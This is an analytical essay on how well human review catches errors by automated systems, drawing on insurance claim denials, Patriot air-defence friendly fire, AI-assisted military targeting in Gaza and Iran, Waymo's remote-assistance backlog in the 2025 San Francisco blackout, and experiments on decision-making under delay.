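In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver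 deserves some blame, but Uber had designed a job that laboratory research suggests people do badly.

Reviewers have not always been the ones blamed. ProPublica named several of the doctors who signed Cigna's denials, but the patients in California sued the company. In Poland, counsellors feared being blamed for disagreeing with the computer, because that was the choice they had to justify in writing. More generally, the EDPS says operators may hesitate to override a system for fear that its recommendation will turn out to be correct. If managers investigate only overrides, a cautious employee has an incentive to approve everything. To remove that incentive, managers would have to examine some approvals just as closely.

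### What a named reviewer makes possible

Requiring human review can be useful even if reviewers catch few errors, because it gives people grounds to challenge how an organisation made a decision. Cigna's patients lost their claim that the company owed them benefits, but those still in the case can argue that Cigna broke its promises, and California law, by failing to have a doctor decide each insurance claim individually. Without that requirement, they might have had to prove that particular denials were wrong, which few people would do over a bill for a few hundred dollars.

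A named reviewer can also explain a decision and answer questions about it under oath. The patients' lawyers have asked to question ten people connected with PxDx. But the director who denied 121,000 claims in two months is unlikely to remember any particular one.

The ability to appeal depends less on having a human reviewer. Van Terheyden got his $350 because his plan allowed an independent review, and an insurer could offer the same review for a denial that no doctor had signed. Polish job seekers had a counsellor with the final say but no procedure for appealing their category. Under the GDPR, adding a human reviewer can reduce people's rights. Article 22's specific right to contest a decision applies when the decision is solely automated, so people may lose that right if a reviewer does just enough for the review to count as meaningful. The Court of Justice gave the risk of such a gap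 in protection as one reason for its SCHUFA ruling.

Appeals also help only the people who file them. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and even if all of them succeeded, the other 285,000 denials would stand, right or wrong. Cigna points out that its reviews took place after treatment, so a successful appeal could repay the patient in full, though van Terheyden had to wait until seven months after his test for the independent reviewer's decision. But an appeal can't undo a death, so the review has to stop a fatal decision before it takes effect.

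## Human vetoes in air defence and military targeting

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. The battery's operators had about a minute to notice the computer's mistake.

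### What the Patriot crew saw

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because the jet had just begun to descend and its flight path fitted the software's criteria. The British board of inquiry thought these criteria far too broad, since they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

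The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply because its equipment had a fault its aircrew didn't know about. The operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, and the battery had intercepted a real Iraqi missile the day before. They fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed.

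The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. This crew also lacked its usual communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The board thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if it had had a fuller picture of the airspace. The accident is weak evidence about the effect of speed alone, because the crew was short of information and training as well as time.

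In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist on the Patriot air defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot can't fire until an operator authorises it (human in the loop), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage each step.

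The general who asked for a study of the accidents described the Patriot operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The British inquiry describes the crew as deciding to launch, while the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes Patriot's operation in Iraq as "largely automatic". The operating mode may have made little practical difference. Hawley argues that a highly automated weapon is in effect fully automatic if its crew doesn't know when to doubt it.

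### Why waiting was not safe

A coding agent can usually wait for approval without doing harm, but if the symbol on the Patriot screen had been correct, a missile would have hit the battery while the crew was still checking. Holding fire on every doubtful track would also have endangered the people Patriot was protecting. The Defense Science Board found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

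*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the war. Two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements hit the coalition's own side. The rate looks much lower, about one in 20,000, when measured against the roughly 41,000 coalition flights, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If the system had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile and crews had fired every time, they would have shot down about as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

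The Defense Science Board concluded that a design suited to heavy missile attacks was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. But it also expected future conflicts to be more demanding. Hawley warns that in a mass attack, operators who try to control each engagement could be overwhelmed. The same crew may therefore need to distrust the computer when there are few threats and rely on it in a heavy attack, without knowing in advance which situation it will face.

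A short delay might still have saved the Tornado. The British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting as long as is safe gives a crew more evidence, but less time to recover if its first shot misses. This crew had learned to fire quickly instead of waiting.

### A safeguard that also failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley says they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the launchers couldn't fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 under this arrangement, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

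In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, without intending to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired at once. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from US Central Command. In that account, crews at two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch.

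If Hawley is right, the officer gave approval without realising it. If Central Command is right, several people reviewed the threat, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same kind of error may have misled them all.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can give permission. The restriction did no damage only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

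The Army later added a setting that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, and it taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when crews faced situations they hadn't trained for. Requiring consent lets operators refuse an engagement, but they still need a reason to refuse.

### What Petrov had that the Patriot crews lacked

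On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) recounts that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning to be false and told his superiors so.

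Petrov had minutes to think, because a missile launched from the United States would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive. He later said he already distrusted the system, which was new. He also doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. Soviet ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

The Patriot crew had at most a minute to decide, and they had learned to trust the computer, which had been right the day before. A single missile heading for a radar battery was also what they would expect to see in a real attack, so they had no obvious reason for doubt.

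Waiting was safer for Petrov too. His job was to report an attack, not to launch a response, and if he had been wrong, ground radar could have detected the missiles some minutes later. His decision shows that a person can catch a catastrophic false alarm, but we can't estimate how often people would from one success, and a failure might have left no one alive to report it.

### Target lists in Gaza

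A person who approves targets from a list may have hours or days before a strike but thousands of names to review. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham based the report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

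Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a report in which one officer said they spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". In The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, an officer gives the same figure and mentions handling dozens of targets a day. The two officers may be the same person, so the 20-second figure could rest on one person's memory. According to Fortune (2024), the military had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

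The IDF, Israel's military, denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

The denial describes what analysts must do, but not how long they take. Both accounts could therefore be partly true, if the rules required an independent examination and some officers completed it in 20 seconds. But they conflict on whether the system identified suspected militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. No independent observer seems to have timed the reviews or measured how many mistakes they caught.

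If the officers' account is accurate, lack of time may not explain the short reviews. An officer who approved 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each would have spent only 20 minutes a day on them. The Guardian reported that the system identified 37,000 potential targets. A hundred officers could have checked them all in 23 eight-hour days at half an hour per target, or in 370 days at a full day per target. Whether the volume made proper review impossible depends on how much checking a decision to kill someone requires and how many people an army assigns to the work.

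Before the war, a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, according to the +972 report as reproduced in Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*. Software can speed up finding targets without speeding up approval much, which leaves more targets waiting for approval.

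### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports these figures and a statement by the head of US Central Command that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Much of the work used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets.

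None of these figures shows how long a person spent reviewing each target. The 13,000 strikes average about 340 a day, but planners probably chose and checked some of the targets before the war, and the number of reviewers isn't public. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says officers "supposedly" review every target, and reports analysts' concern that officers have less and less time to do so. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former officials told O'Connor (2026) that people may be unable to keep up.

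CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour. Drew Cukor, who founded the project behind it, says that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, a team could work ten times as fast and still spend three times as long analysing each target.

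But the staffing figures CSIS quotes imply that software replaced some of the analysis as well as the gathering. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If the output was the same, staff time per target fell to about 1% of its earlier level, which is less than the 3% of their time that Cukor says analysts had spent on analysis. The two figures are rough and come from different settings, so the comparison is only a reason to measure error rates, which CSIS does not report.

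On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, cites a Bloomberg report that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. In October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and AI's role remained unresolved.

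David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision to strike the school in Iran, but that may have offered little protection. If that person relied on an old image, they might have found nothing wrong, however long they studied it, unless they also had time to request a new one. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

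Reviewers who assess targets one at a time can also miss whether the strikes collectively achieve anything. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that these systems aim to generate as many valuable targets as possible, but don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory.

### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each shot. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. People can exercise that judgement by deciding where to deploy a weapon, what it may attack and when to switch it on, after which it can fire by itself.

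The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Patriot's automatic mode was meant for attacks much like these.

The Tornado accident offers some support for this approach, because someone could have narrowed the missile criteria to fit the threat from Iraq before the war, when there was far more than a minute to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. The advocacy group wants certification before the military awards a contract, so that officials can see where a system is likely to fail.

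The word "appropriate" sets no minimum review time or detection rate, a weakness shared by the EU's rules for civilian AI. Hawley says that a similar requirement for "positive human control" applied to air defence systems for roughly 20 years, but nobody clearly defined it. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army built or used the systems, and officials could consider it met by having "a warm body at the system's control station."

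The directive also covers software like Maven less fully, because it governs weapons, and a program that recommends targets for people to approve is not itself a weapon. The laws of war still apply to strikes based on those recommendations, but the directive sets no minimum time for an officer to review a recommendation before accepting it.

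## Waymo's remote helpers in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Unlike a Patriot crew, which may have to decide before more evidence comes in because a real missile would arrive first, a driverless taxi can stop and wait for a person's answer. That normally takes seconds. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, then sent so many requests for help that some stood at junctions for minutes at a time.

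### How a car gets help

Waymo's cars drive themselves, and nobody watches them continuously. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of remote workers, called Remote Assistance agents. An agent looks at the scene, answers a question or suggests a path, and takes the next request, usually from a different car. The agent doesn't steer or brake. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents give advice that the software can use or reject.

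The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes also ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its state regulators, that the cars wait until an agent deals with the request. A human is in the loop only for that decision, and nobody is on the loop for the rest of the drive.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if no remote specialist responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. In the blackout, the cars apparently stayed in contact but got slow answers, and some that needed confirmation stayed where they were.

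### What happened on 20 December

The table combines Waymo's filing with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights go dark. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
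| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later, one is still on hold. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
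| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day. |

Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark traffic lights in the first few hours. Its representatives later testified that cars encountered more dark lights and sent more requests as evening came, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun sets at about five o'clock in San Francisco in late December, so darkness may also have made junctions harder to judge, though Waymo doesn't mention this. A shortage of agents probably doesn't explain every obstruction, since the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests.

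Suspending the service stopped new trips, but the cars already out still had to cross intersections where the traffic lights were out to park or return to a depot.

The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. City staff believe that many more incidents went unrecorded because employees prioritized emergency work over paperwork. They also say it is hard to separate the harm the cars did from the harm the power cut would have done anyway.

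Waymo runs a hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also attributed the hotline's slow answers to the surge in remote-assistance requests. But the hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response.

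### Were there 1,500 stalled cars?

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so no more than 829 can have stalled there. Waymo has not said how many did. The cars had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of nearly two per car. The commission defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside help. SFCTA says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar figure, but this must be a count of stoppages, not cars. The city's transport agency reads the filing the same way.

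Waymo says the 1,593 stoppages include some caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour rather than by waiting for an agent. The cars also got through most dark junctions without a long stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, over four for every stoppage.

In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, including some cars parked out of the way of traffic. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks carried out 62 and that emergency workers moved two more cars. The city, however, has records of emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents.

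The total number of stoppages is a poor measure of disruption, because a two-minute stop and a fifty-minute stop each count as one event. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that on 9 January the company had also refused to give the commission the number of stoppages, citing trade secrets. Waymo published that number three weeks later.

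### Enough helpers for an ordinary day

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Waymo hasn't published the number on duty on the evening of the blackout, two months earlier. It also keeps secret how often its cars request help. The example below uses the February staffing, but the request rates and handling time are assumptions.

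If each car needs an agent's answer once every 30 minutes, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute, enough to keep 50 of the 70 agents busy. The agents can answer up to 140 requests a minute. If the cars run into difficulty independently, the number of requests typically varies by about ten from one minute to the next, and fewer than one request in 200 has to wait for a free agent.

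If 400 cars are in a blacked-out district and each asks for confirmation at a dark light after every four minutes of driving, they add 100 requests a minute, even though they are only 13% of the fleet. The agents have room for 40 more requests a minute, so the backlog at first grows by 60 a minute.

As more cars stop, fewer new requests arrive. If the agents keep up with requests from elsewhere, the district settles at 160 cars moving and 240 standing still, with each car spending about six minutes at every dark light. The 160 moving cars send 40 requests a minute, exactly as many as the agents can answer, so the queue stops growing, but only because most of the cars are already waiting in it.

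The real evening was probably milder. The hour in the example would include 2,400 stops of about six minutes, while Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in eleven hours. But the agents may be able to handle fewer requests than 70 people normally could, because each can take only the kinds of request they are certified for. Some of the 70 also belong to a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police.

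Sharing agents between cities helps in a local surge of requests, because San Francisco can draw on people who would otherwise be helping cars elsewhere. It would help much less if a faulty software update affected every city at once.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops when its software is unsure may delay a few drivers, but hundreds of cars doing so can jam a district, and some will stop in front of an ambulance. This was less likely when Waymo introduced the confirmation checks, which it says it did "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment." The company says it is now adapting them to its current scale.

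Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies driverless cars, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pausing in a live traffic lane should not count as a safe fallback. Engineers grade driving automation in levels, and a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a person's help. If a car would pause in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in level 3.

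Pulling over would have been a better default on many streets, but in a traffic jam, a car may have no free kerb to reach, or another stopped car may be in its way. Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another.

Even a parked or queueing car can become an obstacle if it waits long enough. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that on 4 July 2026, idling Waymos ran out of battery in heavy holiday traffic and blocked the road for hours.

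### Fewer requests, better triage or more staff

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request help. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason for the dark lights and lets them cross more decisively. In the worked example, if cars requested help at only one dark light in four, they would add 25 requests a minute instead of 100. The 70 agents could handle this with little waiting. Keeping waits as short through staffing alone would take about 30 more agents, who would have little to do on an ordinary day.

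Marking a blackout is a narrow fix. It won't reduce requests after an earthquake leaves rubble on the roads or when a festival crowd fills them.

Waymo has also set up internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. On 20 December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the worked example, the queue would grow most in roughly the first ten minutes. An alert could cut much of the delay, but only if someone acts on it quickly. A circuit breaker would go further by automatically limiting new trips once requests or waiting times passed a set level.

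Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a similar approach in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote helpers are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available taxis, adds helpers or moves work to another centre. Air traffic managers likewise limit the number of aircraft entering busy airspace. A limit on taxis has to take effect early, because fewer trips would not help cars that are already stuck.

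Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits the timeline, since the cars were doing what Waymo designed them to do. But the design and the operation are hard to separate, because a rule that makes a car wait for an answer is safe only if someone makes sure answers will come.

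Waymo says it has also created a triage system for operational problems. Smith suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can cause worse delays than a shortage of helpers alone. For example, if five cars are lined up at a junction, answering the third car's request achieves nothing until the first two have moved. A helper who treats each request separately may not know this.

The most urgent request is often from a car that is blocking an ambulance, but it may look the same as hundreds of others. Waymo would have to learn about the ambulance from the crew, from dispatchers or from the car's sensors. On 20 December, the dispatchers were on hold. The city's fire and emergency departments have asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, which could keep cars out of an emergency scene before anyone has to call. At the March hearing, Waymo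 would not commit to this.

Waymo also did not say how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges. Its fleet has since grown by half, to 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Keeping the February ratio would require about 105 agents. Waymo argues that its cars make fewer requests for help per mile as its software improves. That may be true on average, but the number of agents needed in a surge depends on how many cars request help at once.

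### What fewer confirmations might cost

Confirmation protects people only if agents sometimes stop a car from making an unsafe crossing. Waymo has not published how often this happens at dark traffic lights. Dropping the check would not reduce safety if agents approve every crossing and the cars would have crossed safely anyway, but it could cause crashes in the next blackout if agents stop one dangerous crossing in a thousand.

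Waymo told KQED that its cars crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident. This is encouraging, but even with no crashes in 7,000 crossings, the true crash rate could be as high as about one in 2,300, at 95% confidence. Agents had also approved an unknown share of the crossings, so the record doesn't show how safely the cars would have crossed without them. Waymo's good overall crash record doesn't establish how safe the cars are at dark junctions either, because it comes almost entirely from driving with working lights.

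Waymo could learn more without waiting for another blackout. It logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so it could count how often agents told cars to wait at dark signals and use the recorded sensor data to check whether crossing would have been dangerous. It could also replay dangerous crossings to agents under time pressure and measure how often they spot the danger.

Remote agents also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies had all assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's software didn't catch this error, so combining a person and a machine gave less protection than it appeared to. Agents might make more such errors if they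 hurry during a surge, but Waymo has released no error rates that would show whether they do.

Software that acts without human input can also make mistakes in rare situations. In November 2026, US regulators began examining whether a Waymo software update had failed to stop the company's cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations under investigation occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

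The same month, Waymo recalled its cars over their behaviour at junctions where police direct traffic by hand. In one collision, a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. Police also directed traffic at some of San Francisco's dark junctions during the blackout on 20 December. A car that treats every dark light in a marked region as a four-way stop could go when an officer wants it to wait. Waymo says it completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

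Waymo could keep the confirmation check only for dark junctions where its software is least certain or detects a person directing traffic. Whether this would be safer depends on how well the software identifies the cases that are hard for it, as with the guard in Turan's simulation.

### What officials have asked for

San Francisco can't regulate driverless cars because most of that power belongs to the state. In February 2026 it asked state regulators to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about the plans and test them in joint exercises. It also wanted companies to disclose the number, length and location of stoppages. Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulators needed to address in their current rule-making.

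AB 1777, a state law from 2024, required companies to provide a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which emergency workers could reach a human operator within 30 seconds. This would have helped the dispatchers who waited on hold. But the law doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an agent, and a quick answer is useful only if the operator can get the car moved.

Markey asked seven companies in February how often their vehicles needed remote help, and all seven refused to say. In his report, he also criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce and don't need a US driving licence. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the industry's remote assistance. Markey's office says a planned bill would set standards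 for the location and qualifications of remote workers, for network delay and for reporting.

Network delay had little to do with the trouble in San Francisco. Waymo's signals typically take 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. The difference is a tenth of a second, while each of the 1,593 stoppages lasted at least two minutes. Reporting would be more useful if it included request rates, waiting times in the worst hour and the number of agents on duty. Regulators could then estimate how large a surge a company could handle.

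The city's concerns went beyond power cuts. On 4 July, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped public shuttles (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026). KQED doesn't say whether a shortage of remote agents contributed. Waymo said its cars had handled other large events successfully, including World Cup matches. Later that month, Mayor Lurie asked the state to require companies to prove, before deployment, that their cars can cope with large crowds and changing traffic patterns.

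## Experiments on people who control systems with delays and feedback

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymos that each stopped as a precaution blocked one another. A person who judges decisions one at a time can miss this kind of harm, however long they take, because it comes from how the decisions combine. For decades, researchers have used simulated companies, forests and towns to test how well people control systems in which this happens.

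### How harmless approvals add up

Suppose a power line can carry 90 units, and each new connection adds 2. The first 45 approved connections bring the line to its limit without harm, but the 46th trips it. The limit is a threshold, a level beyond which a small addition has a large effect. The 46th request looks just like the first, so a reviewer who reads only the request has no reason to refuse it.

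A running total would solve this problem if connections took effect at once. With a delay, the reviewer also has to count approvals that don't yet show on the meter. Suppose customers connect a month after approval and the meter reads 60, so the line seems to have room for 15 more. If 20 approved customers are still waiting to connect, the load will reach 100 even if the reviewer approves nobody else.

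Feedback occurs when the results of a decision change the conditions for later decisions. If an overloaded power line trips, its load may shift to neighbouring lines and overload them too. Feedback can also work through people, for example if quick approvals attract more applicants.

A running total can't capture every interaction. Two software changes may each work alone but fail together, and 100 changes form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2). At six minutes a check, reviewing each change takes 10 hours and reviewing every pair takes 495 hours. Most pairs probably don't interact, so a reviewer who knew which ones could interact would have far less to check. But identifying those pairs takes knowledge of the whole system, which the individual requests don't contain.

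### The beer game

The best-known experiment on delay and feedback uses a board game about distributing beer. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published as a journal article in 1989) analysed how teams of four played it. The players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and decides how much to order from the supplier above. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and an unfilled order for a case costs $1.

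Customers buy four cases a week, then eight a week from week 5 on. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not communicate. Sterman kept the 11 games with reliable records, a sample of 44 students and executives.

The teams' costs averaged $2,028. A simple ordering rule, using only information the players had, would have cost $204. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players, because Sterman tuned the rule by simulating the same demand they faced, which they didn't know in advance. Still, they turned one small, permanent rise in demand into a boom and a slump. Customer orders rose by four cases a week, but the factory's orders rose by 28 on average, to a peak of 32. Backlogs were worst around weeks 20 to 25, and then unwanted beer piled up.

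Sterman found that a short formula explained about 71% of the variation in a typical player's orders:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − S − βL).

Here S is the player's stock minus any backlog, L is the beer already on order, and S′ is the player's target. The player corrects a fraction α of the shortfall each week and counts a fraction β of the beer on order. If the formula gives a negative number, the player orders nothing.

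The average β was 0.34, so players overlooked about two-thirds of the beer that was already on its way. Only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of it. One factory manager had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. With those values, a player who is 20 cases short and waits three weeks for deliveries orders 13 extra cases each week, or 39 in total, before any arrive. A player with the same α who counts everything on order would order 13 extra cases, then about five, then about two, and end up close to the 20 needed.

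That manager's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, although the distributor never asked for more than 20. In another team, the distributor's orders reached 50, but the factory manager took into account all the beer already on order and reduced the swings. One person who tracks decisions already under way can therefore steady a system that others are disrupting.

Afterwards, Sterman asked players to draw what customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe the real figures. Few thought their own decisions had caused the swings. Many said better forecasts would have helped, but even a perfect forecast would not stop a player from repeating orders for beer that had not yet arrived.

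The game's time pressure can't explain all of these errors, because Sterman had found the same ones in an earlier experiment in which one person managed investment in a simulated economy with perfect information and no time limit. Slowing an automated system down to a reviewer's pace would not prevent errors that people make even with unlimited time.

### Stronger feedback and slower reports

Researchers have to vary a system's features separately to find out which ones cause trouble. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) had students set production for a simulated firm over 30 periods. In some trials, production also affected sales, and Diehl varied the strength and delay of this effect. The students knew both settings before each trial.

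A score of 1 meant that a student's costs were as low as possible. Students averaged 0.70 when production had no effect on sales, but only about 0.48 when the effect was strongest, whether higher production raised or reduced sales. The length of the delay made no measurable difference, but with only nine students, this was weak evidence that delay is harmless. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) later reported that performance worsened with longer delays as well as stronger feedback.

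The kind of delay also matters. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish the time before a system starts to respond (dead time), the time the response takes to have its effect (the time constant) and the time before the person learns of that effect (information delay). With central heating, the boiler may take two minutes to start and the room an hour to warm, while a phone app may show the temperature from ten minutes ago. Someone who sees on the app that the room is still cold can't tell from that which delay is responsible.

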